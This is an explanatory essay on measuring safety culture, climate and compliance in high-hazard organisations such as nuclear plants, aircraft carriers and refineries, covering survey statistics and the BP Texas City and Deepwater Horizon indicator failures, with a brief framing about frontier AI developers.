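# Measuring safety culture and compliance in high-hazard organisations, and in AI developers

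## Why organisations with few accidents need other ways to measure safety

Safety measurement in high-hazard organisations means judging how well a nuclear plant, chemical works, airline or similar organisation controls its dangers, without waiting for a disaster. Specialists survey staff, check that protective equipment and procedures work, study small failures, and report the combined results to the people who have to act on them. Most of the methods come from nuclear power, oil and chemicals, and aviation. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have a similar problem. The worst accidents that people fear from their systems have not happened, so the developers cannot measure safety by counting them.

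Counting accidents is a good way to measure safety when accidents are common. A city can count crashes to see whether its roads are getting safer, because it has thousands of them a year. A reactor operator can't do this, because major accidents are too rare. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance. The first has about a 99% chance of going ten years without one, and the second about a 90% chance. The second plant is ten times as dangerous, yet after ten years the two will most likely have identical records. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety, and it gets weaker as accidents get rarer.

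### Where the term "safety culture" came from

Two nuclear accidents pushed the industry to look beyond its accident record and its hardware. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Investigators for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were "management problems" rather than hardware problems, as J. N. Sorensen recounts in the NRC's *Safety Culture* (2002), a survey of the field. They also criticised the NRC for having "virtually ignored" operator training and the management of the companies that ran the plants. *Three Mile Island*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, adds that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time before the accident but had thought most of them unimportant.

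The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of outside experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported on that year's reactor explosion at Chernobyl. The group relied on what Soviet experts told it, put much of the blame on the operators, and called for a "nuclear safety culture" in every plant. It took another five years to define the term. *Safety Culture* (1991) describes it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". The group admitted that dedication and a questioning attitude are intangible, and proposed looking for tangible signs of them. It also expected every organisation to respond "But this is what we do already", so it attached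 a long list of questions for self-examination.

A year later, in 1992, the same IAEA group had to revise its account of the accident. The Soviet experts had not told the 1986 meeting about a flaw in the shutdown system. Under some conditions, inserting the rods that should stop the reactor would at first raise its power. The revised account gave far more weight to the design and dropped several of the charges against the operators, but it repeated the charge of poor safety culture, now against Soviet nuclear plants in general. A diagnosis that fits two quite different accounts of the same accident doesn't explain much by itself. In his survey for the NRC, Sorensen similarly complained that the group had "simply assumed" a link between good culture and safe operation. The link may well exist, but someone has to measure both culture and safety to find out.

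### High-reliability organisations and normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a bleaker lesson from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that parts that look separate can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last too quickly, and with too little slack, for anyone to intervene. In such systems, small faults will eventually combine into something the operators cannot understand in time. Adding safety devices may not prevent this, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

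At about the same time, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began instead with organisations that could easily have failed disastrously but had not, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. They chose the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric's (PG&E's) Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. An organisation that runs a hazardous, complex operation for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect became known as a high-reliability organisation.

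Aircraft carriers were the most extreme case. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that almost the whole crew of a ship changes about every forty months, and that many of the sailors are barely out of their teens. The ship is formally a steep hierarchy, but even the most junior sailor on the flight deck has the authority and the duty to halt flight operations without asking anyone. Superiors may review or criticise his judgement afterwards, but they do not penalise him for being wrong.

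The crew also check each other constantly. Before an aircraft lands and catches a cable, sailors must set four separate braking engines for its weight and speed, while up to a dozen people around the ship listen in on the settings. By April 1987 aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the USS Enterprise, requiring about a million settings, with no recorded case of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. But the Navy did not treat a wrong setting as reportable if someone caught and corrected it, so nobody recorded how often the ship had come close to such an accident.

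Rochlin and colleagues also saw danger rise without an accident. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training period, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. The researchers judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. There was no accident, so anyone judging safety by accidents alone would have concluded that the cut had not made the ship less safe.

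Karl Weick, who had joined the Berkeley group early on, and Kathleen Sutcliffe later drew five habits from studies like these. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises them. People in high-reliability organisations are preoccupied with failure. They study every near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and they treat a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They are reluctant to simplify, and have people with different backgrounds examine the same odd event. They stay sensitive to operations, so a few people always know what the system is doing and keep asking whether its known inputs explain it. They commit to resilience by practising for surprises. And they defer to expertise, so in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. An observer can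 look for all five habits on an ordinary day, which makes them interesting to anyone who wants to measure safety.

Most of this research can't show whether the habits cause the good record. Roberts concedes that most of it "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers pick organisations they already think are reliable, or ought to be, and then look for what they have in common. An organisation that had a major accident might have had the same habits, and nobody can tell without studying some that did. She also finds it disconcerting that the label has become a marketing term.

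The high-reliability label also applies only to the operations that were studied, and reliability there does not guarantee reliability in the rest of the organisation. The Enterprise ran aground on a rock off San Diego around the time of the study, and one of PG&E's gas pipelines later exploded at San Bruno, California. Neither event refutes the Berkeley group's findings, which were about flight decks and a reactor, not navigation or pipelines.

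In 1993, Rochlin avoided the after-the-fact problem by defining these organisations according to the demands they face instead of their records. For instance, they must maintain both safety and performance, and they cannot rely on trial and error because the first error may be too severe to allow another trial. This removes the circularity, but an organisation can meet such a definition and still be bad at safety, so the label no longer indicates how well it is doing.

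The accident record is unlikely to settle the dispute between Perrow and the Berkeley group either. Perrow can say that an organisation with a long accident-free run just hasn't had its accident yet, and his opponents can say that any organisation that has an accident had stopped behaving reliably. If Perrow is right, no score can rule out an accident, and it may be sensible not to run some technologies at all. If the Berkeley group is right, good habits can prevent accidents for a very long time. Either way, the people in charge need to know what state their safeguards are in today.

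### The basic terms

A company that stores petrol in large tanks may fit each one with a high-level alarm and a valve that shuts off the flow, because vapour from an overfilled tank can ignite and destroy the site. The alarm and the valve are critical controls, meaning barriers or activities whose failure could allow a major accident. Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents, such as explosions, by keeping critical controls working. Personal safety means protecting individual workers from common injuries such as falls and cuts. Companies usually track personal safety with the recordable injury rate (often written TRIR), which is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Handrails and gloves can lower that rate while the alarms deteriorate. BP's Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon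 drilling rig both had good injury figures before their explosions in 2005 and 2010.

The site's manager could count how many tanks overfilled last year. This is a lagging indicator, a count of events in which the organisation did not achieve a safety outcome it wanted. She could also check each month what share of the alarm tests her staff had done on time, and how many alarms had passed. This is a leading indicator, a routine check that people are carrying out a critical control as intended. The overfill count is harder to dispute, but she gets it only after the failures have happened. She can review the test results every month, though they are useful only if the alarms are what actually prevents a fire.

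Compliance means doing what rules, procedures and commitments require, and it is not the same as being safe. Chernobyl's operators were supposed to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the reactor core. They broke this rule on the night of the accident, but the IAEA group found a deeper problem in the staff's apparent belief that meeting the limit was enough, wherever the rods were positioned. Rods in the wrong position could not shut the reactor down quickly, so a crew that followed the rule could still have been in danger.

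Safety culture now usually means the shared beliefs, values and habits that affect how an organisation treats danger. Safety climate is narrower. It means how much priority staff think safety really gets at a given time, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. For example, a climate survey at a petrol site might find that workers this month believe their supervisor would never delay a delivery over a faulty alarm. This attitude is part of the site's culture if three supervisors in a row have behaved this way and new recruits learn within a week not to ask for a delay.

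A learning loop runs from noticing a problem, through reporting and investigation, to a change that someone then checks for effect. In the case of Chernobyl's shutdown flaw, the problem was found and reported, but the changes were never made. Specialists found the flaw in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and said he would correct the design, but he never did. The engineers also planned to restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but they never did, and, in the IAEA group's words, "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many people had thought that the dangerous conditions would never arise, but in 1986 they arose at Chernobyl in almost every detail.

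Feedback loops also fail at the first step if people are afraid to report. Under a just culture policy, staff can report honest errors without punishment, though managers still punish reckless acts. The Navy takes a similar approach to the sailor who halts flights by mistake.

A scorecard is a small set of measures of different kinds, reported together with targets or thresholds. The petrol company's scorecard might show overfills, alarm tests, overdue repairs and staff survey results on one page, with a rule that deliveries stop when too many repairs are overdue. A similar early system was the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, which the NRC set up in 1980 to combine its staff's findings on how well companies ran their plants. Every measure on a scorecard needs validity, the degree to which it reflects what it is supposed to measure. A measure tends to lose validity once it becomes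 a target, which is known as Goodhart's law.

### Who uses the measurements

A plant manager needs prompt, detailed information, such as which alarm failed this week and on which tank. Board members, who may oversee dozens of sites and will never inspect the equipment themselves, need a few figures to help them judge when to ask harder questions. Those figures should preferably come from someone who does not report to the plant manager. In 1991, the IAEA group recommended that large organisations have a separate internal unit to scrutinise safety at their plants and report to senior management.

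Regulators need figures they can compare between companies and defend when a company disputes them. They also have to be careful what they take on. Sorensen warned that regulation can backfire if it seems to shift responsibility for safety from the operator to the regulator.

The public has to decide whether to accept the risk at all, but has the least access to the information it needs. Even experts can be misled when they assess an organisation from outside. In 1986 the IAEA's advisers blamed the Chernobyl operators for breaking a rule against running the reactor at low power, but later learned that no such rule had existed. They wrote in 1992 that their first report would certainly have been different if they had known about the design of the control rods.

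One set of numbers will not suit all these people equally well. A company that publishes a figure to reassure the public has a reason to keep that figure looking good, and staff may stop reporting near misses candidly if they expect newspapers to publish their reports.

Anyone building a measurement system first has to define safety culture precisely enough to survey staff about it. They then need indicators for the controls that prevent major accidents, and they have to be careful when interpreting rates based on a handful of events. These measures go into a scorecard that triggers action, and the scorecard has to be tested against what happens. Reports and investigations have to produce lasting changes, and the scores have to withstand gaming and be open to checking by outside assessors. These steps make it possible to ask what carries over to AI developers, what an AI developer's scorecard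 would contain, and how far anyone should trust it.

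## Defining safety culture and surveying staff about it

The IAEA group's 1991 definition of safety culture, an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes", gives an assessor very little guidance on where to look. Researchers, regulators and companies have since proposed many other definitions. For measurement, they differ mainly in the method they imply: questioning staff, watching them work, reading the records, or spending months on site working out what everyone takes for granted.

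### What each definition makes measurable

The psychologist Edgar Schein described organisational culture as three layers. The outer layer is artefacts, which a visitor can see or hear, such as safety posters, protective equipment and who speaks in meetings. The middle layer is espoused values, which are what people say they believe. The core is basic assumptions, which the group learned because they once solved its problems, and which it now teaches newcomers as the correct way to see things.

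Members can't report the core of their culture directly, because they hardly notice it until they meet a different one. Guldenmund explains in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* (2010) that a researcher has to infer it. She collects artefacts and statements, guesses at an assumption, predicts where it should show, and checks. At a petrol site where everyone says that safety comes first, she might suspect that people really assume tanker drivers must never wait. She would then predict that operators silence doubtful alarms more quickly on days with a queue. She repeats this process until new material no longer changes her conclusions. The result is a description rather than a score, and Guldenmund asks whether another researcher would have arrived at the same one.

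James Reason, a psychologist who studied organisational accidents, broke safety culture into parts that managers could try to build. *Towards a model of safety culture* (Cooper, 2000) summarises them. The goal is an informed culture, in which the people running a system know what state it is in. They can know this only if staff report errors and near misses (a reporting culture), which depends on a just culture. The organisation must also be able to reorganise itself when facing certain dangers (a flexible culture) and change in response to what it learns (a learning culture).

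Reason's parts of a safety culture suggest things to count, such as near-miss reports per month or the share of agreed repairs completed. They also show why one count can mislead, since reports could fall because staff make fewer errors or because they are more afraid to report them. An assessor has to ask staff about that fear to find out which explanation is right.

The US nuclear industry preferred lists. For years it described safety culture as principles and attributes, while its regulator, the NRC, used components and aspects, and plant staff became confused about what the essentials were. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) brought the two vocabularies together. INPO, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, is the industry's own safety organisation. Its list has ten traits:

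- **Individuals:** personal accountability, a questioning attitude and safety communication.
- **Managers:** leadership accountability, decision-making and a respectful work environment.
- **Management systems:** continuous learning, problem identification and resolution, an environment for raising concerns, and work processes.

Each trait has more specific attributes, and some are precise enough to check. For instance, one attribute under decision-making is that staff should have to show an action is safe before going ahead, rather than having to show it is unsafe before anyone will stop. An interviewer can pick a recent disputed job and ask whether staff had to show it was safe or unsafe. Other attributes, such as treating everyone with dignity, would suit any employer and have little to do with reactors in particular.

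Cooper, a psychologist and safety consultant, complained that researchers were using attitude questionnaires alone to measure safety culture. He divides it into what people think, what they do and the systems around them, and uses questionnaires for the first and audits for the last. To measure behaviour, an assessor reviews the last two years of accidents, which often involve a fairly small number of behaviours, and puts the safe version of each on a checklist. Trained observers then record what percentage of the time staff act safely.

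Cooper's division is probably the most useful of these for building a measurement system, because the instruments can contradict each other. If staff say that reporting matters but hardly anyone files a report, and an audit finds that the form needs three signatures, the problem is probably the form. However, observers using the checklists can see a missing glove more easily than a wrongly set alarm, and a list drawn from past accidents leaves out kinds of accident that haven't happened yet. On a hazardous site, the checklists therefore tend to measure personal safety rather than process safety.

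### Can anyone score a culture?

Managers usually treat culture as something an organisation has, which they can inspect and improve, while many social scientists think it is closer to what an organisation is. Glendon and Stanton call these the functionalist and interpretive views in *Perspectives on safety culture*. On the interpretive view, all members create the culture together, including those in subcultures that may disagree with management, and attempts to engineer it from the top are likely to fail.

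The sociologist Susan Silbey pressed this objection in *Taming Prometheus* (2009). She sees culture as the setting in which people's actions make sense, not a force that causes those actions, so nobody can install a better one to prevent accidents. She also objects that companies that try end up measuring the attitudes of individuals, often those with the least authority, and shift responsibility for safety onto them. After the Texas City explosion, BP named worker fatigue as a root cause. The independent panel that reviewed BP's refineries traced the fatigue to management, which had met production needs with routine overtime instead of hiring more people. A questionnaire that asked operators whether they took personal responsibility for safety would not have revealed management's role.

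Guldenmund is more sympathetic to the project but uneasy about it. Anthropologists try to describe cultures without judging them, but anyone who studies safety has to judge, because a habit that gets people killed is bad even if it fits the local culture. He also counts questionnaire answers as espoused values, which means that surveys can't measure the core of a culture.

They could both be right about culture, and surveys would still be useful. An operator either expects trouble for reporting her own mistake or doesn't, so anyone can estimate the share of a plant's operators who expect it this month by asking a random sample. Expectations like these make up the plant's safety climate, which can be measured without a theory of culture.

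Glendon and Stanton favour the interpretive view, but they accept validated questionnaires as measures of climate. They compared answers to a 58-item questionnaire at one industrial organisation in 1994 and 1997, and found that seven of its eight scores had improved. Work pressure was one of the seven, although staff still thought they had too little time and too few people. The comparison can't show why the scores improved, but managers can use it to decide what to work on next.

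Silbey's point about power still holds despite this reply, because a survey only covers what its designers thought to ask about. They need to ask about staffing, overtime and budgets, and executives should have to answer too. The US Navy's aircrew survey has an item on whether people get enough time, staff, money and equipment to do their job. O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues found in *Identifying and Addressing the Limitations of Safety Climate Surveys* (2011) that it was one of only four positively worded items that more than 7.5% of respondents rated unfavourably.

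### Why compliance needs its own measurement

A good climate score does not show that people follow procedures. *Assessing safety culture* (Wright, Canham and Watson, 2017) describes organisations where staff routinely worked around maintenance rules to keep to the schedule, while managers strictly enforced the rules that protected maintenance workers from injury. Staff there could truthfully have agreed that their employer took safety seriously. After derailments at Hatfield, Potters Bar and Grayrigg, Britain's rail regulator noticed that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, had pushed workplace safety hard but paid much less attention to whether people followed procedures and finished maintenance on time.

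Written records are not enough either, because a procedure only describes what managers intend and a signature doesn't prove that the work was done. Suppose the petrol site's log lists twelve alarm tests as completed last month. An observer who accompanies the technician may find that he tests only the eight alarms he can reach from the walkway and signs for the other four. Compliance would then be 67%, although it would be 100% if measured from the log.

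The assessor then has to find out why. The technician may be careless, or the procedure may call for scaffolding that nobody has ordered. Wright and colleagues ask whether a result could count as good if 30% of staff said operating procedures were impractical. At such a site, stricter enforcement might only produce more false signatures.

NRC inspectors are cautious about judging a plant's culture from broken rules, since repeated lapses of the same kind are better evidence than a single one. If a worker does maintenance without an approved work order, the inspector records a finding and may tag it with a wider weakness, such as poor control of work. Under the rules in force in 2011, inspectors generally needed at least four findings with the same tag within twelve months before they treated the weakness as a theme.

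### Choosing whom to ask and what to ask

In the summer of 2010, researchers surveyed staff at nearly every nuclear plant in the United States. The survey illustrates most of the steps in a serious climate survey. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) call it a survey of safety culture in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, though by the usual distinction it measured climate. Two of them worked for the NRC and one for INPO. They wanted a score for each site that they could compare with its operating record.

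They began with lists of everyone who worked at each site, including long-term contractors, and picked about 100 people per site at random. Random sampling matters because volunteers, or people chosen by managers, may not think like the rest. Of the 6,333 people invited, 3,031 responded (48%), and 2,876 gave usable answers. These came from 63 sites (97% of the total), an average of 46 people per site.

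The sample resembled the workforce in its mix of jobs, but the half who didn't respond may still have held different views. People who distrust management may also distrust its surveys and not answer them. Wright and colleagues have seen response rates of 70% or more where managers and supervisors explained the survey in person, and about 15% where a company relied on e-mail.

Respondents also need to know which kind of safety the questions are about. If one thinks of handrails and another of reactor cooling, their answers are not comparable. Wright and colleagues ran matched questionnaires on workplace safety and product safety in parallel at the defence company BAE Systems. Several items in the nuclear survey specify nuclear safety, as in "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals".

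Morrow and colleagues drafted 110 items, drawing on INPO and IAEA guidance, the NRC's inspection programme, earlier surveys and industry experts. Respondents rated each item on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or answered "do not know". The researchers then cut 50 items. Blanks and "do not know" answers showed that some had confused people or did not apply to their work. Others had little to do with the rest of the questionnaire, or nearly repeated another item.

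### Finding out what the answers have in common

Nobody wants to read 60 separate results, so researchers look for groups of items that people tend to answer alike. Factor analysis does this by treating each answer as a reflection of a few hidden quantities, called factors. In the simplest case:

answer = loading × factor + noise

An item's loading shows how strongly it tracks the factor. Morrow and colleagues split their respondents at random into two halves. In the first half they ran an exploratory analysis, which looks for groups of related items without assuming a structure in advance. It found nine groups, which accounted for 58% of the variation in the answers. In the second half they ran a confirmatory analysis, which tests how well a structure fixed in advance fits the data. Splitting the sample guards against mistaking a coincidence in one set of answers for a real pattern.

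The researchers judged the fit adequate, though one of the two indices they reported was 0.88, a little below the 0.90 that analysts commonly look for. The nine factors also overlap heavily, so a plant manager who receives nine scores learns fewer than nine separate things. Sites that scored high on management commitment nearly always scored high on decision-making (a correlation of 0.93), and management commitment alone correlated 0.98 with the total. At BAE Systems, too, most items reflected a single overall attitude to safety, and Wright and colleagues found that the grouping changed somewhat from one assessment to the next.

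Internal consistency is the degree to which the items in a group give the same message. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r between them, its standardised form is:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The nuclear survey's 60 items had an alpha of 0.98, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.45. Three items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of only 0.71. Even if the 60 items had an average correlation of only 0.2, alpha would be 0.94. A long questionnaire can therefore easily have a high alpha, which doesn't show that the items measure one thing or that this thing is safety climate.

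Many published surveys report little evidence of their quality beyond Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. In *Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings*, da Silva, Bornia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies that used safety climate questionnaires of 7 to 81 items. They used COSMIN, a standard checklist, to grade how thoroughly each study had validated its questionnaire, and rated four studies very good, three adequate and 20 inadequate. All 27 reported some measure of internal consistency, but often without confirming the groups of items it applied to. Very few had tested whether items mean the same thing to different groups, such as welders and engineers, or workers in Iran and Sweden. Without such a test, a gap between two groups' scores may only reflect differences in how they read the questions.

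The grades are harsh in that COSMIN gives each property the lowest mark a study earned on any part of it. Some studies did badly because they reused an established questionnaire without testing it again. The Nordic Occupational Safety Climate Questionnaire, a widely used set of 50 items, got the top grade for its original validation and "inadequate" in several later applications. The questionnaires also cover similar topics, which da Silva and colleagues sorted into management of safety, worker involvement, working conditions, and organisational resources such as training. A company is probably better off adapting a well-tested questionnaire and checking it on its own staff than inventing another.

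### When a site average means something

Averaging the answers at a site makes sense only if the people there have something in common that people elsewhere don't. Researchers check this by comparing two kinds of variation. The within-site mean square, MSW, measures how much colleagues at the same site differ from each other. The between-site mean square, MSB, measures how much the site averages differ, scaled so that it would come out about equal to MSW if sites didn't matter. The ratio MSB/MSW is called F. With n respondents per site, two intraclass correlations follow:

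ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (n − 1) × MSW) = (F − 1) / (F + n − 1)

ICC(2) = (MSB − MSW) / MSB = 1 − 1/F

ICC(1) is the share of the variation in individuals' answers that is accounted for by the site where they work. ICC(2) is the reliability of the site averages, roughly the share of the differences between them that is real rather than due to chance in who answered.

Morrow and colleagues report an F of 3.71 for the nuclear survey as a whole. With 46 respondents per site, ICC(1) is 2.71/48.71, or about 0.06, so only about 6% of the variation in people's scores is between plants. The other 94% is between colleagues at the same plant, who have different jobs, supervisors and temperaments. Most of these individual differences cancel out in an average of 46 people, so the plant averages are fairly stable. ICC(2), which measures this stability, is 2.71/3.71, or about 0.73, above the common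 rule-of-thumb minimum of 0.70.

An ICC(1) of 0.06 gives some support to the interpretive critics. If safety culture is something a whole plant shares, this survey found little of it.

Small differences between sites may also be due to chance. Individual scores averaged 5.61, with a standard deviation of 0.79, so a site average based on 46 people has a margin of error of about ±0.22. Two such sites have to differ by about 0.3 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so ranking a plant that scored 5.7 above one that scored 5.5 would mostly reflect chance.

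Averages from smaller groups are less reliable. With 30 respondents, the minimum that Morrow and colleagues aimed for at each site, the reliability of the site's average, ICC(2), would be 0.64. About 16% of the respondents worked in operations, or seven people at a typical site. If operations teams differ from each other as much as sites do, the average of seven people has a reliability of 0.29. Reaching 0.90 would take about 150 people.

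The same calculation for each of the nine factors gives very different results:

| Factor | Items | Alpha | F | ICC(1) | ICC(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment to safety | 20 | 0.96 | 5.09 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Decision-making | 5 | 0.88 | 3.29 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Prioritising safety | 4 | 0.83 | 3.17 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Safety communication | 7 | 0.87 | 2.87 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Questioning attitude | 6 | 0.85 | 2.65 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
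| Supervisor responsibility for safety | 6 | 0.88 | 2.20 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Willingness to raise concerns | 6 | 0.90 | 2.06 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Training quality | 3 | 0.78 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Personal responsibility for safety | 3 | 0.77 | 1.42 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Both ICC columns are calculated from the published F ratios and the average of 46 respondents. Morrow and colleagues report different estimates for some factors. Their ICC(2) is above 0.70 for four of the nine factors, while the ICC(2) calculated from the F ratios is clearly above 0.70 only for management commitment.

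The six items on willingness to raise concerns correlate well with each other (a high alpha), but about half of the variation between site averages is noise (a poor ICC(2)), so it would be unwise to rank plants by this scale. Personal responsibility does worst because nearly everyone agrees with items like "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". The average was 6.54 out of 7, which leaves little room for good plants to score higher than bad ones.

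The ICCs compare sites with each other, so they cannot tell a group of plants where everyone agrees from a group where everyone disagrees in the same way. A separate index of within-group agreement looks at one site at a time. It compares the variance of the site's answers, s², with the variance they would have if people had answered at random:

r(WG) = 1 − s² / ((A² − 1) / 12)

A is the number of response options. On a seven-point scale, random answers have a variance of 4, so a site whose answers to an item have a variance of 1 scores 0.75. This score can overstate agreement because it assumes that people with no shared view would use the whole scale. If they would only choose answers from 4 to 7, the variance of random answers is 1.25 and the same site scores 0.20.

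Low agreement may itself be the finding. Suppose half of a plant's staff, all in maintenance, answer 4 when asked whether safety comes before production, and the other half answer 7. The average of 5.5 looks respectable but matches neither group's answer. Agreement is only 0.44, which is a reason to examine the departments separately.

### Careless, fearful and flattering answers

These statistics all assume that people read the questions and answered honestly. O'Connor and colleagues planned to run a factor analysis on 110,014 questionnaires from the US Navy's aircrew survey, completed between 2000 and 2009, but found such odd patterns in the answers that they wrote about those instead. In 8% of the questionnaires, the respondent gave the same rating to all 52 items they examined. In another quarter, the respondent used only two of the five ratings.

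Some of these people may have thought that everything was equally fine, but answers to the five reversed items suggest otherwise. Agreeing with a reversed item, such as "Command leaders permit cutting corners to get a job done", is unfavourable. About 4.5% of all ratings were unfavourable, compared with 16% on the reversed items, probably in part because people had stopped reading closely or misread the wording. Identical answers also became more common over the decade, and more so after the Navy made the survey compulsory in 2004. Carelessness can even raise alpha, because someone who ticks "agree" for every item is perfectly consistent.

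Fear is harder to detect. Asking for department and job allows a survey to compare groups, but it can also identify respondents. About 3% of the nuclear respondents worked in chemistry, which is one or two people at a typical site. A plant manager who saw the results by department would know what those people thought of him. An outside organisation can hold the answers and withhold results for very small groups. Full anonymity protects people better, but it prevented the Navy's researchers from linking one person's answers from year to year, so they couldn't tell whether individuals had changed their minds.

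People also rate their employer too favourably. In workshops, Wright and colleagues have heard staff call their organisation "proactive" and then give examples of managers reacting only after something went wrong. Averages in the nuclear survey mostly fell between "somewhat agree" and "agree", but nobody can tell whether that is good without a comparison. Grading scales don't help much, because their thresholds differ. One that Wright and colleagues reproduce gives its top grade from 82% of the maximum score, while another requires 90%, so a site scoring 85% would be outstanding on the first and average on the second.

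INPO recommends watching trends instead of absolute values. This is sensible as long as the way people answer stays the same, but in the Navy it changed.

Timing can also distort a trend. A survey two weeks after a serious accident will reflect people's shock, their anger at managers, or a safety campaign that may soon end. Scores could rise or fall without any lasting change in how the organisation works. A fixed schedule makes it harder to pick a flattering moment, though an extra survey after an accident can still be useful if nobody treats it as part of the regular series. The Navy required its squadrons to take the survey twice a year, and again within 30 days of getting a new commander.

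### What interviews and observation add

A survey can show that maintenance staff trust their managers less than operators do, but not why. Interviews and group discussions can uncover the reasons, because people give examples and the interviewer can ask what happened next. These methods reach far fewer people, though. Wright and colleagues recommend combining at least questionnaires, workshops and focus groups, and adding observation, documents and past incidents where possible.

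Each method is biased in its own way. Observers mostly see formal routines, so they tend to rate an organisation as competently managed. Incident investigations focus on failures, so they make it look worse. The assessor can be more confident when the methods agree, but otherwise has to work out which one to discount. Wright and colleagues sometimes lower the rating from a workshop to match the examples participants gave in it.

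*A Paradigm Shift In Organisational Safety Culture Evaluation And Training* (Cram, 2015) proposes assessing culture from records that companies can already keep, such as accidents, training and overdue actions, instead of repeated surveys. This spares staff another questionnaire and avoids the problem of careless answers. But many of these records exist only because someone chose to report something, and fewer people report when they are afraid. Records may therefore look better in organisations with a worse culture, so it still makes sense to ask staff whether they would speak up.

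Surveying staff also leads them to expect action. Wright and colleagues advise companies not to start an assessment unless senior managers will support it and act on the results. Staff who see the findings together with a clear plan may gain confidence in management. If they hear nothing more, they may conclude that management doesn't care much about safety, and the survey will have made the safety climate worse.

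## Choosing indicators for the controls that prevent major accidents

The main mistake is judging process safety by the injury rate. In 2004 BP's chief executive praised the company's Texas City refinery for its "best year ever" in safety because its injury rate was low. On 17 March 2005 the head of the refinery told his supervisors that safety in the new year "may be the best ever". Six days later an explosion there killed 15 workers and injured 180.

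The sociologist Andrew Hopkins notes in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009) that the refinery's reported injury rate was about a third of the industry average. BP had paid the whole workforce extra for improving the rate, but it did not include deaths, and three workers had died at the site in 2004.

Other figures looked much worse. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates such accidents, reported them in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. By the end of 2004 the site had completed only a third of the actions that its process safety investigations had called for. Before the unit's last start-up, managers also knew that a level transmitter, a sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty, but nobody repaired them, although the unit needed all three to run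 safely.

BP counted the leaks, but nobody's pay depended on them. Cost measures made up 50% of the site's bonus scheme and safety measures 10%, and in 2003–2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate. Until 2003, the formula had also included the share of process safety actions that staff completed on time. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the site's process safety manager linked the fall to the measure's removal from the bonus. Budgets were also tight in those years, so the change to the bonus may not have been the only cause.

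The staff knew the plant was dangerous. In late 2004 consultants surveyed 1,080 of them and reported an exceptional fear of catastrophic accidents. Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". BP's executives considered intervening but decided against it because injury rates had improved. Relying on the injury rate did harm, because it led executives to discount better evidence.

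Other sites besides Texas City have had major accidents despite low injury rates. In 2010 an explosion killed seven workers at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, a few weeks after the refinery had won a national safety award based on injury rates. Such cases show that a low injury rate is no reassurance against an explosion, but not that it makes one more likely, since the CSB picked cases where there had been an accident.

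### What BP and Transocean measured before Deepwater Horizon

Deepwater Horizon was a rig that BP hired from its owner, Transocean, to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 the well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 people. Executives were visiting the rig at the time, partly to celebrate its low injury rate.

The CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes in detail what the two companies measured. BP's 2009 safety report for the Gulf covered some process safety events, such as 26 losses of containment in its own operations. It also had lines for overdue inspections and tests, completed assessments of major accident risks, and completed actions from those assessments. These three lines could have given managers some information about the state of the controls, but BP reported no numbers for them. BP's vice president for drilling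 had personal targets for cutting costs but none for process safety.

Transocean relied heavily on observation cards. Everyone on the rig had to fill in one a day about safe or unsafe behaviour they had seen. Like the checklists in the previous section, the cards mostly picked up personal safety problems. Crew members said that safety meetings dealt with how many cards they had written, not what was on them. In September 2009 Transocean's president, Steven Newman, wrote to senior managers: "I am not convinced at all that we have the right leading indicators." He complained that the company's indicators only counted incidents and had nothing to do with preventing them.

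The company's bonuses had the same weakness. In 2009 financial results determined 70% of an executive's bonus, new rigs 10% and safety 20%. The safety part depended on recordable injuries, the potential severity of incidents, and dropped objects that could have seriously hurt someone. None of these measured process safety separately.

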